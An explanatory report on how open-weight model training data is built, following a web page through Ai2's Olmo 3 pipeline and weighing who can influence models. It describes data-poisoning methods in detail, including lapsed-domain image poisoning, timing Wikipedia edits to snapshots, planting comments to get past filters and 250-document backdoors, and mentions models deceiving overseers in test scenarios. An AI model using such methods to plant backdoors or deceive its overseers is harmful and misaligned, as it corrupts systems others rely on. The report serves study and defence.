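# Points of influence in the data pipelines of open-weight language models

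## How the training data of an open-weight model is assembled

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that a developer sets through training. During training, the program predicts the next token in an existing text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its parameters to predict better. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and in the English web text described below it averages about four and a half characters. A current model makes trillions of these predictions, mostly on text that people wrote for other purposes.

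An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, whether or not its training data is public. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The developer of a fully open model also releases its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Few developers release all of these. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did so with its Olmo 3 models in November 2025, and its announcement, *Olmo 3*, names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as the other notable fully open models.

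In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Midtraining continues this training on smaller, more carefully selected data. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

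Anyone who can get text into one of these stages can affect the model a little, and some may try to do so on purpose. Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists false claims and compliance with harmful requests among the effects earlier researchers produced. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the input. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. Much influence involves no attack. A ministry that publishes thousands of press releases changes what models learn, and so does a developer who prefers science pages to sports pages.

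*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole data pipeline for two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, in enough detail to follow a single web page through it. The models are valuable for this documentation rather than their performance, which already trailed that of the top commercial models at release, as the machine-learning writer Cameron Wolfe points out in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*. Their web filters closely follow those of DCLM, another open corpus, so much of what follows also holds for other open recipes, though it is harder to know whether it holds for Qwen or Llama.

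### From a web page to the pool

An article about a new bus route on a local newspaper's website, along with the readers' comments underneath, would enter the pipeline through Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages that most open training corpora draw from. The newspaper can keep the article out by refusing crawlers, and Ai2 says, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that it does not collect from sites that explicitly disallow it. Ai2 used 104 snapshots of the archive, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents, many of them repeat visits to the same address. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, Ai2's collection for training base models, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large open corpora.

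Up to this point, the site owner has decided whether strangers can write on the page, Common Crawl has decided which pages to fetch, and Ai2 has made every decision since.

**Text extraction.** A web page's code contains menus and layout instructions as well as text. Ai2 used a program called Resiliparse to keep the running text and discard most of the rest. This step removes text from some outside contributors but not others. Graf and colleagues found that such programs can generally extract readers' comments, but that the content of automatically placed advertisements does not appear in the extracted text.

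**Rules and language.** Next came simple rules, and they removed most of the archive:

- Limits on length took out 103.4 billion documents, about 40% of the total.
- Limits on symbols and non-alphabetic characters took out 56.5 billion.
- A check for text that repeats itself took out 32.1 billion.
- A blocklist of web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, took out only 2.3 billion.

A small classifier then removed another 6.2 billion pages that it rated less than 65% likely to be English. These figures depend on the order of the steps, because a page that fails two tests is counted only under the first. About 38.7 billion documents remained, 15% of the original number. None of the rules tests whether a text is true. The whole pass cost roughly $11,300 in rented computing, so the expense does not prevent others from repeating it.

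**Deduplication.** Ai2 removed copies in three rounds. The first deleted exact duplicates, which cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents. The second looked for near-duplicates by breaking each document into short overlapping runs of tokens and comparing the sets by Jaccard similarity, with a target threshold of 0.80. Jaccard similarity is the number of runs two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Ai2 kept the most recently crawled version from each cluster of near-duplicates, which left 9.8 billion documents. The third round deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more across the corpus, keeping at least one occurrence of each. This removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents.

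If forty newspapers carry the same agency story about the bus route under different headers, deduplication reduces the forty copies to about one. More than one can remain because Ai2 searched for near-duplicates within 32 separate portions of the corpus and did not compare copies across portions. Ettinger and colleagues knew that this had a drawback, because earlier research had found that pages with many copies tend to be better. They preferred to start from single copies and set the amount of repetition themselves. After this step, how often a text appears in the training data depends on the developer's judgement of it and hardly at all on how many sites published it.

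### From the pool to the pretraining mix

The web pages then went through two more classifiers. One assigned each page to one of 24 topics, such as politics, transportation or health. On a test set of 20,000 pages, its label matched the reference topic about 76% of the time. The other was a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that low-scoring ones can be dropped or used less. Ai2 had trained it on good examples from collections of chatbot instructions and conversations and from a forum where people explain things in plain language, and on bad examples sampled from ordinary web text. "Quality" here therefore means something like resemblance to a helpful explanation. Ai2 ranked pages by this score within each topic and sorted them into 20 bands, so the bus article was ranked against other pages on its own topic.

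Ai2 ran experiments to decide how much of each topic to use. It trained many very small models, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion tokens, on different mixtures of topics. It measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to a set of benchmark tasks, fitted a regression for each task to predict the score from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. The selected mixture sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software pages. In a larger trial, it improved the average score, though results on 13 of the 54 tasks got somewhat worse. This procedure raises or lowers a topic's share depending on whether the topic helps on the chosen benchmarks, and a later section discusses how that affects a model's politics.

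Within each topic, quality then determined repetition. Let x be a page's quality percentile, from 0 to 1, and f(x) the average number of times that pages at that level appear in the training mix. Ai2 used curves of the form

f(x) = 0 for x < 0.4, and f(x) = C · (x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4.

It solved for C, p and λ separately for each topic, under two conditions. The area under the curve had to equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available, and the curve's average over the best band could not exceed 7. The worst 40% of pages were dropped, and the best 5% could appear up to seven times.

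The pool held 9.31 trillion tokens before this step, and the resulting Dolma 3 Mix holds 5.93 trillion. Web pages from Common Crawl make up 76% of the mix. Academic PDFs make up another 13.6%, which Ai2 gathered with its own crawler, starting from academic sites and paper repositories. Program code accounts for 6.9%, and mathematical web pages for 2.6% after Ai2 repeated them between four and five times on average. Wikipedia, which Ai2 used only in part, supplies 0.04%.

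Of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion contributed at least one token to the mix. That is about a third of the pool and one in eighty of the documents originally crawled, although the second figure is low in large part because many crawled documents were duplicates or fragments. These rates for ordinary pages are a poor guide to how often deliberately planted text survives. Graf and colleagues measured that survival filter by filter, and a section below covers it.

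### Midtraining, and why late text can weigh more

For midtraining, Ai2 assembled a much smaller collection, Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, of about 100 billion tokens. Our bus article is unlikely to be included, because Ai2 drew general web pages only from the top 10% by quality and took about 2% of those documents. These pages make up 22.5% of the mix. Another 5% comes from a crawl of scientific, educational and general sites that Ai2 started from hand-made lists of websites it considered valuable.

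About 57% of the mix is synthetic by the report's labels, mostly exercises, worked solutions and question-and-answer pairs that other language models wrote or rewrote. Synthetic text can still draw on what outsiders wrote. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. These questions make up 5.9% of the mix and contain more than twice as many tokens as Wikipedia contributes to all of pretraining.

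Ai2 chose among candidate datasets by running short trials. It continued training a model on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, then compared the result with continued training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Promising datasets went on to full test runs of 100 billion tokens. Ai2 also searched the mix for benchmark questions and deleted the documents that contained them, to avoid inflating the final scores.

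A document in the small, late midtraining mix can affect the model more than the same document in the large, early pretraining mix, partly because it makes up a larger share of the data. A million tokens of text are about 0.000017% of the pretraining mix and 0.001% of the midtraining mix, a sixtyfold difference. Less training also follows the midtraining document. After a page seen early in pretraining, the model trains on trillions more tokens, which update the same parameters. After a midtraining page, it trains on at most a couple of hundred billion more.

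The learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text moves the parameters, also matters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it had fallen to 0.00003 by the end of pretraining. Ai2 raised it to about 0.0002, about seven times higher, at the start of midtraining and then lowered it steadily to zero. The selected text therefore moves the parameters more at the start of midtraining than text did at the end of pretraining, and this effect shrinks as the rate falls.

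Midtraining used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, yet the 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 and its coding score from 19.8 to 31.9. An earlier report from the same institute, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), also described significant gains on many benchmarks from the first Dolmino mix. A comparison between two late mixes shows the effect of the data more clearly, because the amount of training was the same. The mathematics score was 27.5 when Ai2 left out mathematics, code and reasoning text, and 60.8 when it favoured them and left out question-answering and instruction data.

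These effects came from billions of tokens that Ai2 had built for the purpose, and they do not measure the effect of a single page. Research cited by Ettinger and colleagues suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, so the team concentrated its search for leaked benchmark questions on the data used then. But leaked questions do not always raise a model's score, even when they appear late in training. The team found that a well-known set of school mathematics problems had leaked completely into its midtraining data, and the model scored better on that test after the problems were removed. The leaked copies were apparently in a different format from the test.

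**Long-context extension.** The last stage of base training taught the models to handle documents of up to 65,536 tokens, eight times the earlier limit. It used 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About a third of this text was long academic PDFs, some with added exercises written by an earlier Olmo model. Ai2 discarded the fifth of the documents that compressed most easily and the fifth that compressed least. The other two thirds of the text came from the midtraining mix, so a model could train on the same page in both stages. Late training can also weaken earlier skills, as when the smaller model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 during this stage.

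### Post-training

The newspaper article itself almost certainly plays no part in post-training, which uses prompts, answers and scores. Ai2 collected these under the name Dolci and post-trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, in three steps.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Ai2 used about 2.3 million examples. Many prompts came from public collections, including WildChat, a set of real people's conversations with a chatbot, so ordinary users had a small influence on the data. Most of the answers came from other developers' models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Ai2 removed examples that had unclear licences, contained unfinished reasoning or failed correctness tests. It also removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

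Preference training shows the model two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used 200,000 prompts, with a large Qwen model writing every preferred answer and a very small one writing every rejected answer. The model learns from the difference between the two answers. Training Olmo 3 further only to imitate the large model's answers had made it worse.

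In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each of roughly 105,000 prompts, and training favours the ones that score well. A program checks mathematical results against a reference and runs code against tests. Another model, again from the Qwen family, judges open-ended conversation and gives a score between 0 and 1. Whoever writes the problems, the reference answers or the judge's instructions influences this stage without contributing any text for the model to imitate.

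### What developers publish

Most developers of open-weight models publish only the end product of this chain. Wolfe describes the usual release as the weights and sometimes a technical report. A release may omit even the base model. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 notes that Alibaba did not release the 32-billion-parameter base model of Qwen 3, probably for competitive reasons. Technical reports often give the size of a dataset but not its text. For example, it is public that Meta used 800 billion tokens to extend Llama 3.1 to long documents.

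The table sets this usual practice beside Ai2's. Individual developers publish more or less than the fourth column suggests.

| Stage | Who can add text | What may remove it | Typical open-weight developer publishes | Ai2 published for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Site owners; anyone who can post on their pages | Sites that refuse crawlers; Common Crawl's choice of pages | No list of pages | The snapshots used, which are public |
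| Text extraction | Nobody new | The extraction program | At most a description | The program's name |
| Rules and language filter | Nobody new | Limits on length, symbols and repetition; English test | At most a description | Rules, code and number of pages removed |
| Deduplication | Nobody new | Matching of whole pages and passages | At most a description | Code and the cleaned pool of 9.3 trillion tokens |
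| Quality scoring and mixing | The developer, by repeating pages | Low quality score; low share for the topic | At most a description | Classifiers, method and the 5.9-trillion-token mix |
| Midtraining | The developer; sites and forums it selects; models that write synthetic text | Benchmark trials; search for leaked test questions | At most a description | Pool, 100-billion-token mix and checkpoints |
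| Long-context extension | Authors of long PDFs; the developer | Compression filter | Often a token count; sometimes the base model | Pool, mix and base model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset makers; chatbot users; models that write answers | Licence, topic and correctness filters | At most a description | Prompts, answers and checkpoint |
| Preference training | Models that write the paired answers | Topic filter on preferred answers | At most a description | Pairs and checkpoint |
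| Reinforcement learning | Writers of problems and tests; the judging model | Removal of problems that are too easy | Final weights | Prompts, code and final weights |

Anyone can download Olmo 3's pre-training data. Ai2's *Olmo 3 pre-training* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists the pools and mixes, and the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry records the base model's training data as released and its use as documented. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, continues the practice on a smaller scale with five fully open base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, again with intermediate checkpoints.

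Wolfe suggests that a developer who discloses its training data must leave out some sources for licensing reasons, and that this could explain part of the performance gap between Olmo 3 and the best open-weight models of its size. The gap was modest. On a hard mathematics contest from 2024, the updated Olmo 3.1 Think scored 80.6 and Qwen 3 32B scored 80.8, although Qwen led by wider margins on some tests of coding and logic. The models differ much more in how easily they can be audited. Someone who finds an odd claim in Olmo 3's answers can look for it in the training text, using tools that a later section describes, while someone who finds one in Qwen 3's answers has only the weights and must guess where it came from.

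Even Ai2's record has limits. The published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, though Ettinger and colleagues state that they include every token used. The larger gap is in the synthetic text. Anyone can read the answers that QwQ-32B, R1 and OpenAI's models contributed to Dolmino and Dolci, but the data that shaped those models is not public, so tracing an Olmo 3 answer to its sources can lead to data that another developer has not released.

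## Four views of who has the most influence

Website commenters, governments, developers and other companies' models all contribute to the text in this pipeline, and researchers disagree about whose contribution matters most. Some worry about outsiders who plant text cheaply, some worry about institutions that publish in bulk, and others study the developer's own choices. A fourth group thinks the evidence doesn't yet justify the level of alarm over planted text. Few of these researchers compare the influence they study with the others, so they disagree partly because they measure different things.

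### Outsiders with few resources

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called it "infeasible to manually curate" training datasets with billions of examples. Developers had accepted uncurated data because models cope well with random errors. Deliberate errors are more dangerous, and earlier experiments had produced specific mistakes in models by altering a tiny fraction of the examples. But most of those experiments assumed an attacker who could alter the data. Carlini and colleagues asked whether a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" could get that access, and calculated that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image collections.

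Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus, which would make a larger corpus harder to poison. For the mix Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3, a share of 0.1% would be about six billion tokens, more than twice what Wikipedia supplied. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found instead that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. They conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly the same.

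Graf and colleagues give another reason to doubt the filters, which score whole documents and so don't distinguish a newspaper's article from a stranger's comment beneath it. They also expect people who build models for smaller languages to be more exposed, since a small amount of text has more influence where there are few web pages.

Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, calls creating 250 documents "trivial" but concedes that writing them was never the attacker's main difficulty. It is harder to get the text into a training set and make its effect survive post-training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. The argument depends on one success requiring few resources and being hard to notice. It holds even if most attempts fail and outsiders have far less total influence than a government.

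### Institutions that fill the web

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) think public debate has focused on who owns and regulates the models and neglected who produces the text they are trained on.

Their argument is largely economic. Developers need enormous amounts of text and good text is expensive, so they take what is easy to collect. Traditional publishers are making their work harder to get, and the New York Times is suing to keep AI companies from using its articles without payment. State-owned media have not faced the same financial pressure and often leave their articles free to read. A government that controls the press can also make many outlets print the same message and use censorship to reduce the amount of text that contradicts it. Developers can filter out some of the extra state-media text, but they can't recover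 articles that censorship kept from being written.

The paper uses "state-coordinated media" to mean news text that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. It defines the term by origin because the wording spreads to other sites. Only 12% of the matching pages it found in a large Chinese-language corpus came from known government or news sites.

Joshua Tucker and his co-authors call the whole process institutional influence. "Before AI systems can influence politics, politics can influence AI," Tucker says in UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web*. The mechanism resembles data poisoning, but it can occur without anyone intending to influence a model. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team reports no evidence that governments have tried to influence models this way so far, but it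 expects them to.

Companies, interest groups and religious denominations also publish in bulk, so the argument applies to them too. Waight and colleagues expect the effect to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of one kind of text, repeats its key phrases, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. If so, the effect is least likely to appear in English answers.

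They admit that none of their six studies is decisive alone. Chinese-language text might be more favorable to China than English text even if the state didn't script the news. The case for state influence depends on whether it explains all six results better than alternative explanations like this one.

### Developers who choose the data

Ai2 could decide how often a page appeared in Olmo 3's training mix, which neither a stranger nor a government ministry can do. Its choice of midtraining data greatly improved the model's math performance.

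Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, extend the point from skills to dispositions. They think a base model already has an "alignment prior", the spread of good and bad behaviour that it draws on when prompted to play a character, such as an AI assistant. Much alignment research instead treats the base model as fairly neutral, with values that come from post-training. Developers can shift the prior by adding text to the training data. When about 1% of that data consisted of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, the base model chose the misaligned option, such as deceiving its overseers, in 9% of test scenarios instead of 45%. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered the figure only to 31%.

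Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. An outsider has no comparable chance to choose when documents are added, measure the result and adjust.

Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary web text behaved worse than one trained without discussion of AI. This suggests that novelists and safety researchers had already influenced the first model without meaning to. The paper does not claim that developers have more influence than everyone else, and this result is some evidence against that view.

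Developers can also exclude particular publishers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers removed websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites.

A developer's choices are harder to separate from its surroundings. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl et al., 2026) found that models' judgements of political figures vary with the region where the models were developed. But a developer's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it follows, and the paper says these are difficult to separate from outside. The Chinese state also directly requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content, under rules discussed in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the state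 or the developer has more influence there.

### The case that the danger is overstated

The argument here has mostly been about Russia. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about a third of their answers. A Lawfare article attributed some of these failures to "direct, deliberate attempts to corrupt these systems", a tactic now called LLM grooming. The term covers both text meant for training data and text meant for retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages when asked a question. This has caused considerable confusion, because flooding the web could work by either route.

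Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reply that NewsGuard relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and that it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own small audit, 5% of answers supported a false claim. They attribute such answers mainly to data voids, topics on which few reliable pages exist, so that a chatbot searching the web finds unreliable ones. A user receives a false claim only if the question is very specific, the topic is poorly covered, and the chatbot's safeguards fail. They also see harm in exaggerating the problem, because Kremlin campaigns inflate their own influence to justify their budgets, and panic about disinformation can lower trust in sound reporting.

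Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, blame the earlier alarm on studies that asked a few models a few questions. They built a system for auditing chatbots at scale and found that leading ones repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than previous work suggested. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from NATO's strategic communications centre, found that Russian-language answers about Latvia's election often cited hostile-state sources, but it attributes the difference between languages mainly to retrieval.

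The rest of the sceptical case comes from research on attacks. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another, and fine-tuning on clean data removed more than 85% of the effect in their larger models. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

Retrieval can still do harm. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that monitors disinformation, describes two models' answers to questions chosen because mainstream coverage was missing. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers. A model that rarely links to the Pravda network may also have learned from it in training, since links come from retrieval. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports the network's pages in Common Crawl, so at least some of its text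 has entered the data pipeline.

### What fits together and what conflicts

Much of what the four views claim can be true at once. A stranger might plant a narrow backdoor for very little money, a government might shift the tone of answers in its own language, and the developer could still have more control than either. At the same time, chatbots might seldom repeat Pravda's stories.

Alyukov and Waight, for instance, tested different things, although they seem to disagree. Alyukov and colleagues asked in English about specific false claims, while Waight and colleagues compared how favourably models describe a government in its country's main language and in English. A model could reject an invented story about a biological laboratory and still describe a ruling party in the party's own phrases.

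The claims conflict over filtering. TildeOpen's developers blocked whole websites, which works against a network whose addresses are known. If most state-scripted text appears on ordinary sites, as Waight and colleagues found in Chinese, a blocklist will miss most of it. Developers would then need to recognise the text itself, or outweigh it by adding other material, as Tice and colleagues did for a different purpose. So developers can shape the mix, but they may have less power over text that is hard to distinguish from the text around it.

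Findings conflict more sharply on what happens as models grow. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference after fine-tuning. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the reverse for a backdoor, which survived clean post-training, and more strongly in larger models. Both results may be right, since the two teams planted different content and used different post-training data, but neither can be generalised to all planted text. The backdoor result also rules out the simplest sceptical position, that ordinary post-training reliably removes whatever came before it.

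### The questions that divide the views

Five questions would settle most of what remains in dispute.

1. Does planted text get into the training set? If filters stop nearly all of it, cheap attacks become expensive, though an attacker who can automate the work may simply try more pages.

2. How much does it take? A small fixed number of documents is within reach of a single person. If the effect depends on a share of everything written on a subject, the advantage passes to states and developers, except on topics or in languages where little text exists.

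3. Does the effect last through midtraining and post-training? Users mostly meet the finished assistant, so an effect that disappears before release matters mainly to people who build on the base model.

4. Do narratives behave like backdoors? The evidence for a small fixed number comes from backdoors, while much of the political worry concerns opinions and slanted accounts of events. Clean text seldom contradicts the link between a trigger and its planted behaviour. An opinion about a president competes with everything else people have written about that president, so there is reason to expect a difference.

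5. Can anyone outside the developer detect it? Anthropic thinks that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. But that advantage belongs to whoever holds the data, and researchers also dispute whether publishing it helps auditors more than attackers. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute, since the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained did about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

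## Whether text planted on the web reaches the training set

Planted text can affect a model only if it is still in the corpus when training starts. Carlini and colleagues were the first to show in practice that an outsider could achieve this, by exploiting the way researchers share data.

The study covered ten image collections published only as lists of web addresses, with a caption or name for each picture. Storage costs, privacy and copyright made it hard to publish the pictures themselves, so users had to download them from the original sites. The list stays fixed, but when an owner stops paying for a web domain, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the listed address.

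Domains lapse quickly enough that an attacker could buy some and replace the images they hosted. When one collection of 747 million images was released, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000, because collecting the list had taken nearly a year. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each collection they studied, logged the requests for six months, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In their own copy of a 400-million-image collection, they then replaced 1,000 images for each target, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the altered copy. For 60% of the targets, the model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

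Their other attack bears more directly on language models. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes twice a month. Volunteers usually revert vandalism on the live site within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when Wikimedia copied it. Wikimedia copied articles in a fixed order on a public schedule, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article and edit that article just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of edit records that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. The estimate ignores account bans and limits on how fast anyone can edit, which would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure.

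Maintainers have since fixed part of the problem with image lists. Six of the collections now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the most popular download program can check it. However, the check also rejects images that have only been resized. Of 3.3 million images in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the original. Three collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

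For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order over a full day, which they calculated would protect about 90% of them. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the procedure.

Ai2 distributes the text of its corpus rather than a list of web addresses, so the attack using lapsed domains would not work on people who download it. Wikipedia snapshots remain a possible way in, but they supply very little of the pretraining mix. Most of the mix comes from Common Crawl, and Carlini and colleagues had no ready fix for text planted there, because there is no trusted earlier version of the web to compare a page with and no editor who oversees all of it. They suggest that developers could trust content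 only when it appears on many sites. But Ai2's deduplication discards that information, and a government that gets forty newspapers to print the same article would easily pass the test.

### Comments on ordinary pages

Graf and colleagues measured a route through Common Crawl itself, using the comments that readers leave under articles. They call their analysis HalfLife. It estimates an inclusion probability, which is the chance that text an outsider tries to place on a web page ends up in the final training corpus:

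P(include) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(text survives filtering)

Each probability after the first applies only to text that got through the step before.

To estimate the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from the December 2025 crawl for the marks that comment software leaves in a page's code, and found comments on 3.4%. To test extraction, they used stored copies of pages because posting on real sites could have harmed users. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran Resiliparse, the program Ai2 used. The planted text survived in 71.9% of cases.

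They then put the pages through the filters from Dolma 3. 28.8% of pages passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the English tests, and 47.1% of the remainder scored above the quality cut-off for their topic. Multiplying these rates gives an overall survival rate of 5.5%. A check for duplicate documents made no difference.

The full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.0013, so an outsider who tries a random page has about a 0.13% chance of getting text into the corpus. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an outsider would have to try roughly 190,000 pages.

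| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages tried | | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes English tests | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes quality cut-off | 47.1% | 250 |

Nearly all of the 190,000 attempts are visits to pages with no comments, so the attack would take less work than that number implies. On these figures, the attacker would post about 6,500 comments, and about one in 26 would reach the corpus.

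Planting text in a page's comments barely changes whether the page survives filtering. The survival rate was 7.2% with the original comments and 5.5% with planted ones, a drop that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones the filters had removed, but survival did not improve significantly. Because the filters score whole pages, a short comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it, and an attacker gains little by writing the comment better.

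### How far to trust the estimate

The biggest gap is that the study doesn't account for moderation. Graf and colleagues replaced comments that sites had already published, so they effectively assumed that every planted comment gets past the spam filter and the moderator. They did check that posting works, but on their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with anonymous comments switched on. They acknowledge that protections on real sites could make their figure too high, but they did not measure by how much. If sites blocked 90% of the comments, the attacker would need 1.9 million pages, and if they blocked 99%, 19 million.

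The 3.4% is also hard to interpret because a page can display comments without accepting them from strangers. In a separate count in the paper, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software (23%) accept posts without an account. If the same share holds for the 3.4%, someone without accounts would have to try more than 800,000 pages.

But the two counts are inconsistent. The larger count, 84,429, comes from 100 archive files, yet the scan of 200 files found only about 6,200 pages with comments. Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.16 billion pages in 100,000 files. At that average, 100 files would hold about 2.2 million pages, and 84,429 is 3.9% of that. The 3.4% figure for pages that anyone can post on may therefore be about right, or it may be four times too high. Graf and colleagues do not explain how the counts relate.

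The calculation also leaves out timing. The sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas an attacker needs the crawler to return after the comment goes up. Some pages will never be revisited, but a comment that stays online for years has several chances to be collected, since Ai2 drew on more than a decade of crawls.

The estimate also covers only the steps up to the quality cut-off. Ai2 then decides how much of each topic to use and how often to repeat the best pages, which would remove some of the surviving comments and duplicate others.

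Other developers' pipelines could give quite different results. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three text extraction programs and then applied DCLM's filters to each set. Of all the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one of the three programs. Extraction programs also differ between corpora in practice. DCLM uses Resiliparse, FineWeb uses Trafilatura, and Nemotron-CC, a third large corpus, uses jusText. An attacker who learned which pages survive one pipeline would therefore know much less about which pages survive another.

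It is unclear whether comments would survive more or less often with other extraction programs. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of these programs, Resiliparse let through two to three times as much unwanted page text as other leading programs, which suggests that a stricter one might drop more comments. Yet Trafilatura includes comments by default, according to its documentation. Li and colleagues recommend keeping every page that survives with any of the three programs, which yielded up to 71% more text without lowering benchmark scores. Following this advice would also give planted comments more chances to reach the training set.

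### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues illustrate the size of the threat by comparing their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before any filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Those documents number 9.97 billion, of which 6.67 million come from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

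Counting documents avoids the problem. If someone tried to comment on all 2.16 billion pages of the December crawl, just under 3 million pages with planted text would survive, less than half of Wikipedia's number. The total across several crawls could exceed Wikipedia's, so the claim isn't absurd, but it assumes an attacker who comments everywhere on the web. The comparison also counts a long article with one planted comment as equal to a whole encyclopedia entry. Wikipedia's entries average about 550 tokens, perhaps ten times the length of the planted comments.

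None of this changes the 190,000 figure, which uses crawled pages throughout. The figure has a different weakness, because Souly and colleagues did not plant their backdoor through short comments beneath other people's articles, and 250 such comments may not have the same effect.

There is some direct evidence that text aimed at AI systems reaches the crawl. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files from July 2026. Site owners publish these files as guides for language models, but a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system that reads them. DFRLab also found Pravda pages in the same archive, as a later section describes. In both cases, though, the publishers put the text on their own sites, and Common Crawl's archive is only the start of the pipeline.

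### Why advertisements fail as a route

Advertising does not appear to be an easier way to get text into the archive, even though advertising networks automatically place paid text on other people's pages without the site owner approving each advert. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text adverts. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advert normally loads only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code and triggers an auction for the space, and Common Crawl stores the page without running that code.

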